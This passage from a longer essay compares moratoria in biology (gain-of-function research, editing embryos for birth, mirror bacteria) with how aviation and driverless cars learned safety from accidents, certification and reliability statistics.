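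The Cambridge board had no stake in the research and came to nearly the same conclusion as the scientists, which is decent evidence that the containment rules were not simply self-serving. This agreement does not justify the decision to leave patents, weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda, because the board's task was to judge whether the laboratories would be safe.

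## Later pauses in biology and whether they held

The Asilomar pause lasted seven months, and scientists everywhere observed it. Three later halts in biology have been longer or harder to police. From 2014 to 2017, the American government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Since 2015, scientific bodies have opposed starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. In December 2024, a group of scientists asked that nobody make mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror-image versions of the molecules found in living things.

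| | Virus research, 2014–2017 | Editing embryos for birth, since 2015 | Mirror bacteria, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the halt covers | New federal funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Creating the cells, and research that aims to create them |
| Condition for going ahead | A review of risks and benefits, then a new policy | Safety questions resolved, broad social consensus, regulatory oversight | Compelling evidence that the cells would not be extraordinarily dangerous |
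| Who can enforce it | American funding agencies | National governments | Mainly funders and scientists themselves |
| Research in the meantime | Mostly analysis on paper | Laboratory work on embryos that nobody implants | Work on mirror molecules |
| Did it hold? | Largely, within federal funding | One known breach, in China | Nobody has yet been able to break it |

### The pause on funding virus research

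Gain-of-function research alters an infectious agent so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Scientists do this to predict how viruses will evolve, design vaccines and prepare for outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. But an altered virus could escape and start an outbreak. The public argument began in late 2011, after two teams adapted a bird-flu virus to spread between ferrets. In January 2012, influenza researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the halt lasted about a year.

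In the summer of 2014, one American government laboratory mishandled anthrax and another found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October, the Obama administration paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, and asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects at first, and the NIH later exempted ten of them. Reason (2025) points out that a pandemic caused by a laboratory accident was a mainstream concern before arguments over the origins of COVID-19 polarised the subject.

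The pause was to last until the government had weighed the risks and benefits and adopted a policy. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, analyzed those risks and benefits. In May 2016, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began sending proposals for such research to a special panel before deciding whether to fund them.

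To estimate how often an altered virus would escape, the analysts needed to know how often laboratory workers make mistakes, but hardly anyone had collected good data. The government therefore ended the pause while experts still disagreed about how risky the research was, and adopted a procedure for judging proposals one at a time. This was a missed opportunity to use the pause to learn, because collecting better accident records would not have required anyone to alter a virus.

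The pause held fairly well for the research it covered, because the NIH reads a description of an experiment before paying for it. But it did not bind private or foreign funders, and its definition of which experiments it covered was open to dispute. In 2016, the NIH decided that the pause did not apply to a project to build hybrid bat coronaviruses with partners in Wuhan, China, a decision critics still dispute.

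### The American ban of 2026

A broader policy, written in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that universities and other institutions had already prepared for it when, on 5 May, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. In the same order, the White House told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" immediately. The replacement policy came more than ten months after the 120-day deadline.

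The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bars agencies from funding research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if it could do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a biological agent spread more easily, weakening a vaccine's protection against it and reviving an extinct one. Proposals that might fall under the ban go to a new independent body. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

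The policy sets a bounded-risk standard, again without a number, rather than demanding certainty. A project has the "potential" for a listed outcome only if experts would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", not if they think it possible but highly unlikely. Unlike the 2014 pause, the ban has no condition for lifting it, only a duty to review the policy at least every four years. The ban covers only federal funding. According to the policy, stopping all such work in the United States, including privately funded work, would take a new law.

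Scientists had mixed reactions. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter rules feared the vague wording would complicate matters. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thought the policy could turn out too lenient or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology warned that ending several broadly defined categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

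Tuberculosis is a good example for the critics. About half of the 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 concerned this disease, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A tuberculosis accident would be serious for the people infected, but it would not cause the kind of pandemic whose risk led to the 2014 pause. That pause was easier to defend because it named three groups of viruses, although such a list can miss a new danger. The 2025 suspensions continue until the agencies have issued guidance, which the policy required by mid-November 2026, and set up the review.

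### Editing human embryos for birth

CRISPR, which biologists adapted in 2012 as a tool for cutting DNA, made it much easier to alter an embryo's genes. If the embryo becomes a child, the change is in almost every cell, including the eggs or sperm, and can pass to later generations. Treatments that edit a patient's non-reproductive cells do not carry this risk.

In December 2015, scientists from several countries met in Washington to discuss both uses. David Baltimore chaired the organising committee, which included Paul Berg. Their statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), supported laboratory research on embryos as long as nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. It called any clinical use irresponsible until "the relevant safety and efficacy issues have been resolved", in light of the risks, benefits and alternatives, and there is "broad societal consensus"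 that the particular use is appropriate. Regulators would also have to oversee any clinical use.

Laboratory research can help to meet the safety condition, but it can't produce a social consensus. The committee did not specify whose agreement would count or how to measure it, so an opponent could treat the consensus condition as a permanent veto, while an impatient scientist could decide that a favourable opinion poll was enough.

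He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, went ahead without meeting either condition. *Making sense of it all* quotes the findings of Chinese investigators, who reported that he began organising a secret team in June 2016 and used forged ethics papers to recruit eight couples. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so his team had other people take the blood tests in their place. He aimed to make the children resistant to HIV by disabling the CCR5 gene. In November 2018, he announced the birth of twin girls, and a third child followed in 2019. A court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, according to *Human genome editing*, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences.

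The announcement came just before a second international summit, in Hong Kong. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) criticised He's experiment for its weak medical justification, poor design and secrecy. Doctors already had ways to keep a father's HIV from reaching his child, so the experiment exposed the twins to an unknown risk for little benefit. Yet the statement also proposed that scientists start defining a "translational pathway" towards trials, with standards of evidence and competence. Its criteria included a compelling medical need and a lack of reasonable alternatives, but not a broad social consensus.

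In March 2019, Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and others responded in *Nature* by calling for a global moratorium. They wanted governments to forbid all clinical use for a fixed period, and *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (2019) quotes their suggestion that "five years might be appropriate". After that, each country could decide for itself, provided it first consulted others and met certain conditions. Governments never adopted the moratorium as an international agreement. But China tightened its own law, first in its 2020 civil code and then through a criminal code amendment that took effect in March 2021, as *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* describes. No later birth from an edited embryo has come to light.

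### What embryo researchers learned, and who wants to go ahead

The halt covered pregnancies but not laboratory work, so researchers kept learning. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes the main technical problems with the original form of CRISPR. It cuts both strands of the DNA, and the cell sometimes repairs the break badly or loses a whole chromosome. Newer methods change the DNA without cutting both strands. In June 2026, a team at Columbia University reported that one of these methods, base editing, had worked in human embryos without chromosomal abnormalities or large deletions (Brown, *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies*, 2026).

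Researchers still have to deal with mosaicism, in which the edit reaches only some of an embryo's cells or changes them in different ways. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it might approve an embryo whose other cells carry errors. Nobody can fully determine how editing affects a child over a lifetime, or that child's descendants, without allowing some births. If the safety condition is read strictly, the halt would therefore be permanent. If it requires only that the risk be bounded, a first trial could go ahead after enough work on animals and embryos, with careful follow-up.

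People currently lose little from the halt on embryo editing. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would mainly help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. *Undark* cites an estimate that such couples account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. India may have up to 200 such couples affected by beta thalassemia, a blood disorder, and sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands affected by sickle cell disease. Some promoters of editing agree that disease is a weak reason for it and say they want taller or cleverer children. Geneticists doubt that editing can do much for a trait like intelligence, which depends on many genes. If it could, the halt would come under far more pressure.

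Companies are already testing the pause on gene-edited babies. In August 2025, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie presented the first company to announce publicly that it planned to make them, Michigan Public (2025) reported. It closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. At least two other companies, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, have shown interest in embryo editing. In the United States, a clause that Congress has added to spending bills every year for about a decade stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would implant an edited embryo. Congress could drop the clause in any year. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and one biologist told an audience in 2025 that a well-funded group could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months.

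Three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy gave a very different estimate in May 2025. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) quotes one of their past presidents, Bruce Levine, as saying that scientists lack the tools to make the procedure safe "now and for at least the next 10 years". The organisations want stronger national bans, no academic or financial rewards for people who break them, and limits on access to the necessary equipment and materials. Their members include companies that sell treatments for patients already born, and these companies have a commercial reason to avoid a scandal in their field. The safety argument may still be right, but the ten-year term is rather arbitrary. The research might be ready sooner or still be inadequate in 2035, and a date alone gives nobody a reason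 to do the necessary studies.

In June 2026, the stem-cell biologist Paul Knoepfler took the Columbia result as a reason for a temporary moratorium (Knoepfler 2026, *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*). Tie's new company sees better tools as a reason to reconsider the ban, Stein (2026) reported that September in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*. Both positions fit the 2015 statement, whose committee wanted people to revisit the question as knowledge advanced.

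### The proposal not to create mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth almost always uses only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse them all. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, but nobody can build a whole cell from them.

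In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked on the idea, published a warning in *Science* called *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*. They argued that mirror bacteria could escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise and destroy microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. Much natural food would have the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, which would limit their growth, but some nutrients have no handedness. If the bacteria could live on those, they might spread widely with no way to recall them.

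The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They included cells with built-in safeguards, because safeguards can fail and someone could deliberately remove them. Asilomar's organisers had relied on weakened bacteria to make experiments acceptable, but they were preparing for outbreaks rather than a possible threat to most complex life.

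Researchers can gather some of the evidence without building a cell, for instance by testing how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. Repeated findings that immune defences fail would strengthen the case for stopping. Such tests could confirm a danger more easily than they could rule out every danger, because even if the defences worked, people would still have to judge how far results for separate molecules apply to a living cell. The condition is therefore hard to meet, and in practice it may mean a ban lasting decades.

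The most common objection is that a pause would block useful research. The body's enzymes have trouble breaking down mirror molecules, so drugs made from them could last longer, and Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, mentions the hope of more effective medicines. The 38 scientists did not ask anyone to stop making mirror molecules. A harder case is the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that cells use to build proteins. It would make large mirror proteins much easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Participants at meetings in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September discussed where research should stop. Critics also argue that the technology is so far off that restrictions now would mainly hinder harmless chemistry.

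Official bodies have mostly accepted the warning. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary moratorium in 2025. A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 classifies the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which federal agencies may not fund. The funding ban covers creating organisms and does not mention mirror molecules, which addresses part of the objection but leaves open what to do about a mirror ribosome. According to 虎嗅网, no government has passed a law against mirror life, and scientists disagree about whether to ban it at this stage.

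### Actors, benefits and visibility

A halt is much more likely to be broken when many teams are able to break it. If each capable team independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking it in any given year, the chance that at least one of five teams does so within 20 years is about 10%. With 100 teams, it is about 86%. Creating a mirror bacterium would take years of specialised work, so its present situation is closer to the five-team case. By contrast, many fertility clinics could implant an edited embryo with the help of a competent molecular biologist, and virology laboratories exist all over the world.

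How much compliance a halt needs depends on how much harm one violation can do. He Jiankui put a few children at risk, and possibly their descendants, but China punished him and the halt on embryo editing survived. One escaped virus could cause a pandemic, and if the 38 scientists are right, one escaped mirror bacterium could do even more damage. In either case, a halt that prevented violations no better than the one on embryo editing would be a failure.

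People also comply more readily when they give up little. The mirror-life proposal came before anyone had a product, a patient or a nearly finished experiment to lose, and it did not restrict the useful chemistry. Governments can forbid embryo editing more easily because few families have no other option. The virus researchers had to stop work they were already doing, which many of them thought protected the public. Their halt held mainly because they needed government grants.

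Those grants also made violations visible in advance, because applicants had to describe their experiments. But He's team worked for more than two years before the public found out, even though several scientists abroad knew something of his plans. He then revealed the births himself because he wanted recognition. A company selling edited embryos would have to find customers, so it could not stay hidden for long, but the first children might be born before a regulator acted. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reported that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. Detection could help after an escape, but regulators would need to find a project before it produced a living cell, perhaps by watching for large orders of mirror-image materials.

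In these cases, a demand for prior confidence in safety has been most workable when it came early, named a specific step, allowed related research to continue and was enforced by someone who could review the work in advance. The mirror-life proposal meets the first three conditions and, in countries where public funders enforce it, the fourth. But its record so far is weak evidence that it will hold, because nobody could have broken it yet. If chemists learn to make the parts of a mirror cell cheaply, more teams will be able to attempt one, and governments that want the halt to last will need laws that also cover private laboratories.

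## Learning safety from accidents in aviation

Biologists halted their experiments to prevent a first accident, whereas engineers and officials made flying safer by learning from crashes that killed many aviators. Critics of a precautionary pause are right that people built aeroplanes before anyone understood the risks. Since the 1920s, however, American law has required evidence that commercial aircraft are airworthy, and engineers could have found some of the deadliest flaws on the ground.

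### The first deaths

Orville Wright made the first powered flight in December 1903, and the first death in an aeroplane crash came nearly five years later, on 17 September 1908. Wright was demonstrating an aircraft to the US Army when a propeller broke and the machine hit the ground nose-first, killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. Smithsonian magazine's *After Thomas Selfridge* describes the deaths that followed. Antonio Fernández, a tailor who had built his own biplane, patched a defective part with twine and died when the engine exploded at 1,000 feet. Léon Delagrange died in January 1910 when the wings of his Blériot monoplane folded during a turn. Hubert Le Blon's Blériot failed in the same way that April, yet the company took another two years to correct the wing. No regulator could ground the type in the meantime, so the two crashes did little by themselves to protect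 other Blériot pilots.

More people took up flying, and deaths rose quickly. The Saturday Evening Post's *A Pilot Reflects, Then Grounds Himself* quotes a 1911 article that counted 102 deaths in the United States and Europe since 1908. Sixty-four occurred in the first ten months of 1911, about one every five days.

The American airmail service shows the risk better, because the Post Office recorded who was flying and how far. The service began in 1918, mostly with surplus warplanes that had no radios, navigation aids or instruments. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Mail Fiasco* (2008), 12 of the first 40 Post Office pilots had died in crashes by the end of 1920. Atlas Obscura's *The Pilots Who Risked Their Lives to Deliver the Mail* counts 35 pilots killed between 1918 and 1926. USPS's *List of Airmail Pilots Employed by the Post Office Department* (2023) lists about 200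 pilots hired up to 1925, so roughly one in six was killed. The pilots who died had flown about 900 hours on average, less than an American airline pilot is now allowed to fly in a year.

The airmail service became more dangerous as it grew. In 1919, one pilot died for about every 115,000 miles flown. In its third year, the service flew about 1.3 million miles and reported 19 deaths, or one for every 69,000 miles, according to a Post Office statement in Utah Digital Newspapers. The Post Office partly blamed its new transcontinental route.

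Air Mail Pioneers' *Fatalities in the Line of Duty* gives the circumstances of each death. Among the first few, one pilot had never got used to the type of aircraft, one jumped from 200 feet at the first sign of fire, one lost control in fog, and one hit a tree while trying to land in poor visibility. A propeller killed a mechanic who was starting an engine. These causes were easy to identify, and training, instruments and weather reports could address most of them.

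### Certificates and investigations

President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926, more than 22 years after the first powered flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), today's American regulator, writes in *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation* that companies hoping to profit from flying had pushed for federal rules. They feared chaos as unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots filled the skies, and thought the aeroplane could not reach its commercial potential without government action.

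According to the FAA's summary, the act required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy and investigate accidents. From 1926, American aviation therefore combined learning from accidents with licences and certificates that required evidence of safety before commercial use, though not before invention. The government could wait until that stage because early aircraft carried few people besides their pilots.

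### How the Comet's tests misled its makers

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service with the British airline BOAC in May 1952. It flew at high altitude with a pressurized cabin, so every flight stretched the fuselage and then let it relax. Repeated stretching can crack metal under a load far smaller than the one needed to break it at once, a process engineers call fatigue.

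De Havilland tested the fuselage more thoroughly than the rules required, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. British and international rules required manufacturers to design a cabin to withstand twice the normal pressure difference and test it at 1.33 times. De Havilland designed the Comet cabin for 2.5 times and tested a prototype fuselage at up to twice the normal difference. The engineers also pressurized it to slightly above normal about 2,000 times. They calculated that the average stress near the window corners was less than half of what would break the metal. They didn't expect a more detailed calculation to be more accurate, so they relied mainly on the tests.

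The regulations did not yet require a special fatigue test on pressurised cabins. Rules for one began to appear in the summer of 1953, when Comets were already carrying passengers. De Havilland put the same prototype fuselage through another 16,000 cycles of normal pressure before it cracked at the corner of a window. This looked like a comfortable margin, since the company planned to use each aircraft for only 10,000 flights.

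But de Havilland's earlier strength test had changed the metal, which invalidated the fatigue test. The nearly square windows concentrated stress at their corners, and at twice the normal pressure this stress permanently altered the metal there. This process, called cold-working, made the corners more resistant to fatigue. The Comets that carried passengers had never undergone such pressure, and the FAA puts their fatigue life at only about 1,000 flights.

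On 2 May 1953, a Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing 43 people. An Indian inquiry blamed the storm, which is still the official cause. On 10 January 1954, another broke up near the island of Elba, killing 35. The Comets stopped flying while de Havilland made changes to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested", including metal fatigue in the wing but not in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later, a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the British authorities withdrew the type's certificate.

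The first grounding failed because officials could lift it before anyone had found the cause. They accepted a long list of improvements in place of an explanation. Moratoria in other fields can fail in the same way if people lift them after a lot of safety work that does not address the actual hazard.

### The tank at Farnborough

Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, England, then tested complete aircraft. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* describes how crews made dangerous flights in one Comet to try to reproduce the stresses that had destroyed the Elba aircraft. Meanwhile, engineers built a 112-foot steel tank around the fuselage of another. They filled both the tank and the cabin with water, then repeatedly pumped more into the cabin to imitate the pressure of a flight. They used water because compressed air would have blown the fuselage apart when it failed.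 Water hardly compresses, so the metal only split, and the engineers could see where the damage began.

This fuselage failed at the corner of an escape-hatch window after 3,060 pressurised flights, 1,230 in service and 1,830 simulated. The Elba and Naples aircraft had made 1,290 and 900 flights. The investigators used a scale model to work out where the wreckage would have fallen if a cabin had burst in this way, and sent the recovery ships to a new part of the seabed. Within hours, the crews found a piece of the roof with two nearly square windows for a radio aerial. It showed clear marks of fatigue, and the investigators concluded that the break-up had started there.

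In 1956, Britain began to require fatigue tests on a complete pressure cabin that had not already been through strength tests. Later Comets had oval windows. The accidents also drew attention to a weakness in de Havilland's "safe-life" approach, in which engineers estimate how long a part will last and plan to replace or repair it before then, so a wrong estimate can be fatal. Boeing and others used a "fail-safe" approach, in which other parts can carry the load if one breaks. The modern rule, damage tolerance, combines the two by requiring that an aircraft with a certain amount of damage stay safe until the next inspection is due to find the damage. By the time the much-improved Comet 4 appeared, four years after the grounding, the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8 dominated the market, according to the Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*.

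Engineers could have learned about cabin fatigue without crashes, since they found the flaw by testing a cabin in a water tank with nobody on board. If de Havilland had used a fresh fuselage for its 1953 fatigue test, it would probably have found the weakness before the Elba and Naples flights, which killed 56 people. But the engineers had no reason to doubt that test until the crashes, so in this case engineers mainly learned from use which laboratory experiment to run.

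Engineers also kept learning about metal fatigue after 1954. The FAA lists later accidents that fatigue caused or contributed to, including one in 1988 when an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Four years later, fatigued pins let an engine break away from an El Al cargo plane, which crashed into an apartment block in Amsterdam.

### Half a century of falling risk

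Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measures the danger of flying by the chance that a passenger who boards an airliner will die in an accident or attack. MIT News' *Study* reports the results of a 2024 paper by Barnett and Jan Reig Torra:

| Period | Passenger boardings per death, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
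| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of 39, roughly halving every decade. Barnett credits better technology, such as systems that warn pilots of a collision, along with training and the work of regulators and investigators. The study does not measure how much each contributed, but it does compare countries. In the group with the worst records, passengers were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding in 2018–2022 as in the best group. Airlines around the world buy their aircraft from much the same manufacturers, so a good deal of the safety must come from how people maintain, fly and regulate them.

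ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, counted 387 deaths on scheduled flights in 2025, up from 296 in 2024. The number of fatal accidents fell from ten to four, but one of them killed 260 people. The death rate was 78 per billion passengers, or about one in 13 million. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, uses a different definition and counted eight fatal accidents. Its five-year averages are more informative because a single bad crash can dominate one year's figures. They improved from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

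### Why testing cannot prove such high reliability

American and European regulators set a numerical limit on the risk they will accept. A type of failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which they take to mean no more than about one chance in a billion per hour of flight. This is the bounded-risk standard with a numerical bound, which neither the Asilomar statement nor the AI letter provided. A manufacturer must persuade the regulator that a new design meets the standard before the aircraft enters service, although no practicable test could show that it does.

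Suppose a failure has probability *p* of happening in any hour of flight. The chance of flying *n* hours without seeing it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. Engineers who have seen no failures in *n* hours can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would have made that record less than 5% likely. The largest *p* they can't reject satisfies e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, which gives *pn* = ln 20, or about 3. The upper bound on the hourly failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

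To get that bound down to one in a billion, engineers need about 3 billion hours without a failure. A single aircraft flying day and night would take about 342,000 years to fly that long. If an average airline flight lasts two hours, all the world's airlines combined would take about 40 years at 2025 traffic levels. A single failure along the way would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. A test programme of 3,000 flawless hours shows only that the failure rate is below one in a thousand per hour, a limit a million times higher than the standard allows.

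Certifiers therefore calculate an aircraft's reliability from that of its parts. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems, either of which is enough to control it, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. Engineers can check a rate like that with tests and maintenance records. If the two systems fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in 10 billion, well within the standard.

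The weak point is the assumption that the systems fail independently. If just one hydraulic failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both systems, the chance of losing both is about one in 100 million, ten times too high. Engineers would have to observe thousands of failures to rule out such a rare shared cause. In 1989, fragments from a broken engine cut all three hydraulic systems of a DC-10 over Iowa, and more than 110 people died. The sociologist John Downer examines this reliance on duplicate systems in *When Failure is an Option* (2009).

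Software is harder still, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes technical guidance that omits methods of predicting software reliability from development data because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". For aircraft software, regulators instead check how carefully developers specified, wrote and tested the program. Careful work probably reduces mistakes, but regulators cannot calculate a failure rate from it.

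### Downer's explanation

On this reasoning, nobody should be able to certify that an airliner will fail no more than once in a billion hours, yet airliners have proved extraordinarily safe. To explain this, Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that the official calculations hide the practices that make airliners reliable. He also argues that those practices are much harder for other industries to copy than people suppose.

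The most important of them is that manufacturers change the design slowly. *How to De-Bollocks Cryptography?* (Chkoreff, 2024) quotes a review of the book, which says that the industry has spent 70 years building essentially versions of the same jetliner. A new model starts with most of what engineers learned from the accidents and near-accidents of earlier ones. Its reliability calculation is roughly right because engineers have already found, in older aircraft, most of the shared causes of failure and surprises that the calculation could have missed. Much of the 3 billion hours of testing that no manufacturer can do before a launch has already taken place in other aircraft with passengers on board.

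Airliners have changed a great deal since the Comet. Computers now translate the pilots' commands into movements of the wings and tail, and some fuselages are carbon fibre. Manufacturers introduced most of these changes gradually, often in military aircraft or less critical parts first, which fits Downer's account. A serious difficulty for that account is that almost no other technology has such a record, so it is hard to separate the effect of slow change from the effects of strict regulation, wealthy customers and publicity after every crash.

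If Downer is right, the calculation used to certify a new airliner is reliable only to the extent that the aircraft resembles its predecessors. A manufacturer could follow every step of the procedure for a truly new design and get a number that meant very little.

### The 737 MAX

Even a small departure from a familiar design can be dangerous. Boeing developed the 737 MAX from an airliner that first flew in 1967. The new version had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. Airlines wanted an aircraft their 737 pilots could fly with little extra training, so Boeing had a commercial reason to present the MAX as similar to earlier 737s.

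On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, to push the nose of a Lion Air flight down repeatedly until the plane crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling such a fault, but let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a correction, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX, and the FAA kept it out of service for 20 months.

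Decades of experience with older 737s did not help certifiers judge a function those aircraft lacked. They had also accepted Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. Ground tests could have exposed much of this, for example by giving ordinary crews an unannounced false sensor reading in a simulator.

An accident makes later flights safer only if someone with authority acts on it in time. The second crash was also a failure to learn from the first. Officials had let the Comet fly again in 1954 without knowing what was wrong with it, whereas in 2018 they knew roughly what was wrong with the 737 MAX and let it fly before the problem was fixed.

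Approval of a design also cannot guarantee that a factory will build it correctly. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that should have held it. Nobody died, but someone probably would have if the seats beside the hole had been occupied, as Downer writes in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*.

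### Driverless cars

Companies that develop driverless cars face the same statistical problem, though in a milder form, because human drivers crash far more often than airliners. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, just to show with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are somewhat safer than human drivers would take billions of miles.

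RAND researchers also compared releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that early release would prevent more harm. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, cites this result when asked why it doesn't wait until the technology is perfect. The argument is sound if the cars really are safer from the start, because each year of waiting leaves more of the driving to people, who crash more often. It is stronger still if experience on the road helps developers improve the cars.

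But this is only an argument against demanding near-perfection. RAND's comparison starts from cars that are already safer than human drivers, and a company needs evidence of that before it removes the driver. Cars that turned out to be more dangerous than human drivers would cause more deaths from the first day. Bad early accidents can also delay the technology. In October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi from Waymo's rival Cruise, and the taxi dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, later gave up the driverless taxi business.

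Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026, its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas with no human driver. They had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the company would expect from human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. They also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 93% fewer crashes injuring pedestrians.

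Waymo's mileage is nearly the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock called for, but it is still too small for a reliable comparison of death rates. Even if no crash involving a Waymo car had killed anyone, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, no better than the human average RAND used. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison, and it does not report deaths separately. Serious injuries are far more common, so Waymo can draw some conclusions about them. Measuring them is a useful way around the limits of testing as long as whatever prevents serious injuries also prevents deaths, which seems likely for road crashes because speed and inattention contribute to many of both.

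There are other reasons for caution. Waymo publishes the comparison itself, although the crash data come from reports that companies must file with the federal government, and outsiders can download the data. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so the cars might have a smaller advantage over a sober, attentive driver. The comparison leaves out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped. Waymo also pools results from many versions of its software, so anyone who relies on the total assumes, as an aircraft certifier does, that the next version will resemble the earlier ones.

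Even so, Waymo's cars are probably less dangerous than human drivers in the places where they now operate. The company developed them in stages, starting with a person at the wheel and adding cities gradually. If its cars had begun to injure more people than expected, it could have stopped after a few crashes.

### What made it possible to learn from crashes

Society could tolerate aviation accidents because each one harmed only a small part of it. The deadliest, a collision between two jumbo jets on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Airlines could also manage without a particular type of aircraft. When the Comet and the 737 MAX were grounded, passengers travelled on other types, and the manufacturers lost money while engineers looked for a remedy.

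Crashes are also hard to hide. Aviation has been much worse at dealing with harms that don't involve a crash. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate that from March 2020 to December 2022 about 4,760 people around the world died of COVID-19 because of infections on airliners. According to MIT News, most of the American deaths they attribute to such infections were among people who caught the disease from someone who had flown. Accident investigators did not examine these deaths, and accident investigation did not protect anyone from the deliberate use of aircraft as weapons, which killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the Second World War alone.

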